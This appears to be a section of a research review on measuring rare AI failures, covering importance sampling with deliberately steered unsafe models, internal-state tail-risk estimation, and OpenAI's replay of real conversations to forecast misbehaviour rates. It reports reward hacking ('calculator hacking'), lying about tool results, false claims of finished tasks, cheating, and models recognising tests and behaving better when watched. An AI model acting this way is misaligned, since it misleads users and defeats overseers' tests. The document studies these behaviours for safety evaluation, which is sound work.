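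Testers who don't already know which inputs are risky need a way to find them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used the failures of weaker systems to do this. Their two simulated tasks were driving a car around a track without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid body standing. On the second task, a fully trained agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely to learn from. Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often during training, so the researchers trained a second network on records of those attempts to predict the risk of failure from the starting conditions.

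When they used the predictions to choose starting conditions, they found a failure after a median of 33 attempts on the humanoid task, 3,100 times fewer than with random testing. On the driving task, they needed 198 times fewer attempts. Estimating a failure rate takes more attempts than finding one failure, because the sample has to cover all the ways of failing. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 attempts on the humanoid task, compared with 510,000 for random testing, and 750 on the driving task, compared with 11,000.

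Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, which often found a failure much faster than random testing did. But it found none for one of the five humanoid agents, even though that agent still fell from other starting positions. Their own method can fail for a related reason, because it assumes that the strong agent fails in much the same situations as the weaker ones did. Targeted retraining may undermine that assumption, since it removes the failures the predictor was trained on and may leave other kinds.

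### Making a chatbot less safe in order to measure it

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), applies a similar idea to chatbots. The researchers wanted to estimate p for a single query without sampling tens of thousands of replies. They made a less safe version of the model by activation steering, adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values as it generates a reply. They calculated these numbers from the average difference between the model's internal values on unsafe and safe examples.

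The altered model gives harmful replies much more often. For each harmful reply, the researchers divide the probability that the original model would have written it by the probability under the altered model, and count the reply as a failure weighted by that ratio. If the two models differ too much, a few replies get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. To prevent this, the researchers blend the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first part of the reply.

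They tested five open models on 313 harmful queries. For two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the queries. After 10,000 random replies to each query, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of the queries and Qwen to 64%. An ordinary test with one reply per query would have shown the two models as equal and missed most of the risk. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and could measure a p of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

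Angell and colleagues also addressed the main weakness in the experiments by Jones and colleagues by estimating the probability of any harmful reply rather than of one fixed sentence. But their estimates showed that near misses can be an unreliable guide to failures. They had another chatbot reword each query 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful reply. For one query and one model, the most effective rewording raised p from 0.02% to 45%. Developers who retrain a model until one wording looks safe may therefore know little about whether other wordings are safe.

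The researchers then used estimates from 30% of the reworded queries to accurately predict the worst cases among the remaining 70%. However, this test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every query in the second group closely resembled queries in the first. Accurate predictions for queries about subjects absent from the first group would be stronger evidence.

The method relies on a program to identify harmful replies. If that program wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, a true rate of one in 10,000 would look about 11 times as high. It could also miss a kind of harm entirely, and drawing more samples would not reveal the mistake. Testers also need access to the model's internal values, which outsiders usually lack for commercial chatbots. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. Text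 on a researcher's screen may do little harm, but an agent that can send messages or move money could do more.

Other researchers produce the failures in different ways. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the model's parameters directly and is meant for models that act as agents. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) edits a finished reply in small steps, accepting or rejecting each change. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the sampling to partly written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. This last method might not help with replies that look ordinary until their final words, because it needs early signs of failure to decide which replies to continue.

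### Estimating failures that nobody can produce

Some failures may be so hard to trigger that no search will find an example. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it fake news articles with later dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and realise that it was being tested. The testers would then observe no failures, and importance sampling would estimate the probability of failure as zero.

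Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to estimate such risks from a model's internal workings without finding an input that causes the failure. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a simplified example. Suppose an analysis shows that a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But this estimate depends heavily on independence. If the features always occurred together, the probability would be one in 100.

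Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on three very small language models. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they used the model's choice of a particular next token in response to random text. They measured token probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had to estimate these probabilities using at most 65,536 runs.

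Their main method based on internal values records the network's state just before it chooses a token. It splits each recorded state into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recorded states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability of the target token is the share of these artificial states that would produce it. This method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling.

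Importance sampling must fail in some cases, however. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to calculate from an input but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would give zero. But someone who understood the network could treat its output as random and easily estimate the probability of that code. No one has yet shown that a comparable analysis works for a modern chatbot.

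The scoring in that experiment was also generous. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, partly because many estimates were exactly zero. Developers could not make this adjustment because they would not know the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed the adjustment and found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. The method that recombined internal states tended to overestimate, because the two parts of a state are not really independent.

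Parulekar and Liu proposed an alternative that breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. A chance of one in a billion is the same as nine successive chances of one in ten. Their program starts with many typical internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, creates variations of them and repeats. The new method was usually more accurate than the recombining method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, the recombining method could do better because it tended to overestimate. The new method's estimates can also be wrong if its approximate description of the network's typical states fits badly.

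Estimates from a model's internals could eventually help reduce rare failures as well as measure them, because developers could train the model to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, since the estimate comes from inputs that make the model fail. An estimate from the internals might let developers train against a failure that no tester had triggered. By October 2025 the Alignment Research Center had turned to simpler networks with random weights, hoping to develop methods that always do at least as well as random sampling.

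## Replaying real conversations before a model's release

If a failure is common enough to turn up in a few hundred thousand conversations, developers can take conversations people have had with the current chatbot and see how the next version would reply, without needing to extrapolate from near misses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 models and then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

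### How the replay works

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps. First, the developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after each one. Second, the new model writes the next reply. If someone asked GPT-5.2 to look up a price, for example, GPT-5.4 answers the same request without seeing GPT-5.2's answer. Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Fourth, the developers choose categories of misbehaviour and write a grader for each. A grader is a set of instructions that another language model uses to decide whether a reply belongs in the category. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for that category. Fifth, if the company releases the model, the developers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the results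 with the forecasts.

The replay covers only one reply per conversation. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of the models' use.

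For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine included inventing a tool's results and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. In deployment, the rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

### How the forecasts turned out

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler methods. One used "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. This collection covers nine of the 20 categories. The other method assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

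Across the nine categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). The two methods disagreed in five cases, and the replay was right in all five. If the methods were equally accurate, one of them would be right in all five about 6% of the time, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. With smaller changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

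The replay also forecast the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of model and category, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others, so any method that roughly separates common categories from rare ones will score well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, while GPT-5.2's rates correlate with them at about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

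Before seeing the results, the researchers preregistered the scoring rule and their main hypothesis, that the replay would beat the assumption of no change. The hypothesis failed. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. In the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay had a smaller error than that forecast in eight. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and before a release developers know only which changes the replay predicts. The replay predicted a change from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. The table gives some of the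 best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
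| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts in the table differ somewhat from those OpenAI had before the release. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. In April, after the release, it made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. It later corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods. After those corrections, the replay estimated rates better than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. With the March forecasts, the replay was not clearly better in either comparison.

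OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 5 March, gave an early forecast that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, implying 46.6 violations per 100,000. The real rate was 63.4. A revision meant to make the replay more realistic lowered the forecast to 36.5, which was further off.

OpenAI also concluded in the system card that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in misbehaviour. After release, the rates of lying about tools and calculator hacking roughly tripled, and extremist content became about five times as common. All three remained below 0.25% of replies, so people may disagree about whether the increases were very significant. OpenAI published both its forecast and the later real rates, so outsiders can compare them and judge for themselves.

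### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, ChatGPT uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, which means earning credit in training by doing something other than what the developers wanted.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and OpenAI found it only after the release. It was the most common of the misaligned behaviours in the study's figures. Williams and colleagues later replayed GPT-5's conversations, with GPT-5.1 writing new replies, and ran their automated audit on those replies. The audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. It could detect this new behaviour because only the requests came from the old conversations. A collection of earlier failures would have contained no examples of it.

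This is a single success, with a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. They call it limited evidence of what the audit can detect.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so the researchers concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. That bound is 20/n for a sample of n = 700,000, nearly seven times the 3/n given by the rule of three. It is looser because they assumed that the audit needs at least ten examples to detect a new kind and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. The bound does not hold if the audit can miss a kind that appears ten or more times.

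The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The replay gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the replay implied a large fall when the rate had actually tripled. A developer who had just retrained the model to stop this behaviour would have wrongly concluded from the replay that the retraining had worked.

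Chance cannot explain the error. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means three or four cases in 200,000 replayed conversations, whereas the real rate would have produced about 70.

### Tracing the errors to the replay environment

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed it on its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in failure rates had to come from the replay environment or from chance. To measure the effect of the change in conversations, they kept the environment the same and compared GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies to its own.

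The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used for real users, and they have since dealt with this. In some categories the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so a forecast can be close to the real rate partly by luck.

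The full diagnosis requires the new model's real conversations, so it comes too late to correct the forecast. But developers can replay the current model on its own conversations before they release the next one. If some behaviour is much rarer in the replay than in real use, they have reason to distrust the forecast for that behaviour in the new model.

Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the replay is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to some network services.

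They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A model saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with it, where 50% would be guessing. This shows that the simulated sessions look realistic to a language model, but not that they produce the right rates of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4's rates in simulated sessions were close to its real ones, which is more direct evidence of that. The study also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 but does not compare them with later rates.

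### Why collections of past failures predict poorly

Each conversation in the Challenging Prompts was chosen because an earlier model handled it badly. The collection therefore covers those models' weaknesses, and how often a situation appears in it has little to do with how often it arises in use. According to the system card, error rates on the collection do not represent ordinary use.

On help with violent wrongdoing, the share of bad replies to the Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the test results again got slightly worse while the real rate fell. Both results can be correct, since a model may do worse on the difficult cases collected for the test and better on the many ordinary ones.

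A collection of prompts also stops being informative once models pass all of it. None of the four models gave a bad reply to the extremism prompts, but the real rate went from 0.1 to 2.0 to 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. These ties at zero account for three of the six cases in which the Challenging Prompts failed to predict a large change. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every prompt, which led to an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the replay's forecast was 12.0 and the real rate was 11.4.

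The poor results may be partly due to how the researchers converted test scores into rates. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of only three earlier models. A better conversion might have narrowed the gap in the rate forecasts, but it could not have helped where every score was zero.

The problem gets worse if developers train on the same material. The system card reports two tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Both tests came from the training data, and OpenAI notes that they don't measure how well the model would resist new attacks.

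Past failures are still useful for fixing a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when employees began to use it. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. The company paused access, then built new tests from the incidents, and it reports that improving the model's results on these tests made the model safer in use. OpenAI also says such tests should resemble real use in their length and mix of tasks.

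### Tests that models recognise

A language model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. To measure how recognisable their replays were, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. According to OpenAI, the copies classed 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. For existing tests of ability and conduct, the share was between 98.9% and 100%. Those tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations classed as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

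A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such statements in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the samples from two groups of alignment tests. Reasoning about oversight more generally, such as what a grader might want, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the samples from those tests. On all three measures, the rates in the replay were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

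In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue conversations that contain another model's replies, and it might detect the difference. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring, because when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it wrote that it was in a test 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 times in real use.

Written reasoning can understate how often a model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. In some tests, newer models raise the question of whether they are being evaluated much more often. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that Anthropic's Claude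 Mythos 5.2 considered this question in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. That figure is not comparable with the 5.4% for GPT-5.2, because considering the question is different from answering yes, and the test had a different purpose.

A model's awareness of being tested matters if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic mainly for saying little about this effect. The company's own audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed.

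A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two other Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%, a fall of 40%. When the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the figures were 53% and 7%, a fall of 87%. Part of an apparent improvement can therefore come from the new model responding to signs of a test. The author calls the results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task.

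### What a replay can miss

A replay can only find failures that occur in the conversations it samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would have about a 90% chance of containing no case of it. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest that importance sampling could help measure rarer behaviours, but it would not help with failures that arise only from new abilities or tools that the old conversations never used.

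The graders can also be wrong, and checking the forecasts after release does not reveal their errors because the same grader produces both the forecast and the measured rate. If it misses half the cases of some behaviour both before and after release, an otherwise accurate forecast will match the measured rate, but the true rate will be twice as high. The comparison tests whether the replay resembles real use. Estimating how often the grader detects the behaviour requires a different check, such as having people read a sample of replies.

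For several of the misaligned behaviours, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning. One category, for example, covers claims the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they are not. If a later model reasoned less openly, the grader would flag fewer replies even if the model misled users just as often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so this error may grow.

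People's use of a chatbot also changes. Williams and colleagues tracked the rates weekly and found that, in the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during the same period. The study drew its conversations from a long period, and the researchers now think that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. A new tool or a big jump in ability could change people's requests more than any release in the study did.

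Outsiders cannot run this kind of replay because they do not have the conversations. The researchers therefore tested how well a public substitute would work. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to have published in exchange for free access to older versions of ChatGPT. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

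Outside researchers usually cannot read a commercial model's full reasoning either. When the graders worked without it, the average error for the misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. An outsider could therefore estimate roughly which failures are common and use the same conversations to compare models from different companies. But WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others.

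### Comparing versions trained on different data

A developer who has added training data to reduce a failure could replay the same conversations with the old and new versions before release. Both versions would then have the same opportunities to fail, and the same grader would judge them. When the Austin school district compared illegal passes before and after Waymo's correction, it could not be sure that the cars had equal opportunities to make them in both periods.

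Some replay errors also cancel out when two versions of a model are compared. For harassment, the replay gave rates of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, whereas the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both estimates were much too low, but the two models had roughly similar rates in both the replay and real use. The errors cancel only if they affect both versions equally. If the replay environment suppresses a behaviour in the new version alone, the retraining will appear to have worked even if it didn't.

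A random sample of ordinary conversations can also reveal regressions that nobody thought to test for. In the study's best example, the forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2 was nearly exact.

OpenAI's successive models probably differed in much more than their training data, so the study does not directly test whether replay can show the effect of better data. To measure that effect, developers would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in the added data, as Sun and colleagues did with storms. They would also have to keep the replayed conversations out of the training set, or the replay would partly test the model on examples it had already seen.

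After the release, developers could have the old version respond to conversations people had with the new version. If both versions fail less often in these conversations than the old version did before the release, people's requests have probably changed, and the new training data account for less of the drop in failures.

Rarer failures require more conversations. By the earlier calculation, we need about 46 failures from the old version to reliably detect that the failure rate has halved. At GPT-5.4's real rate of calculator hacking, each version would have to reply to about 130,000 conversations, fewer than OpenAI replayed. At the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, each would need about 2.7 million. For a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, each would need 460 million.
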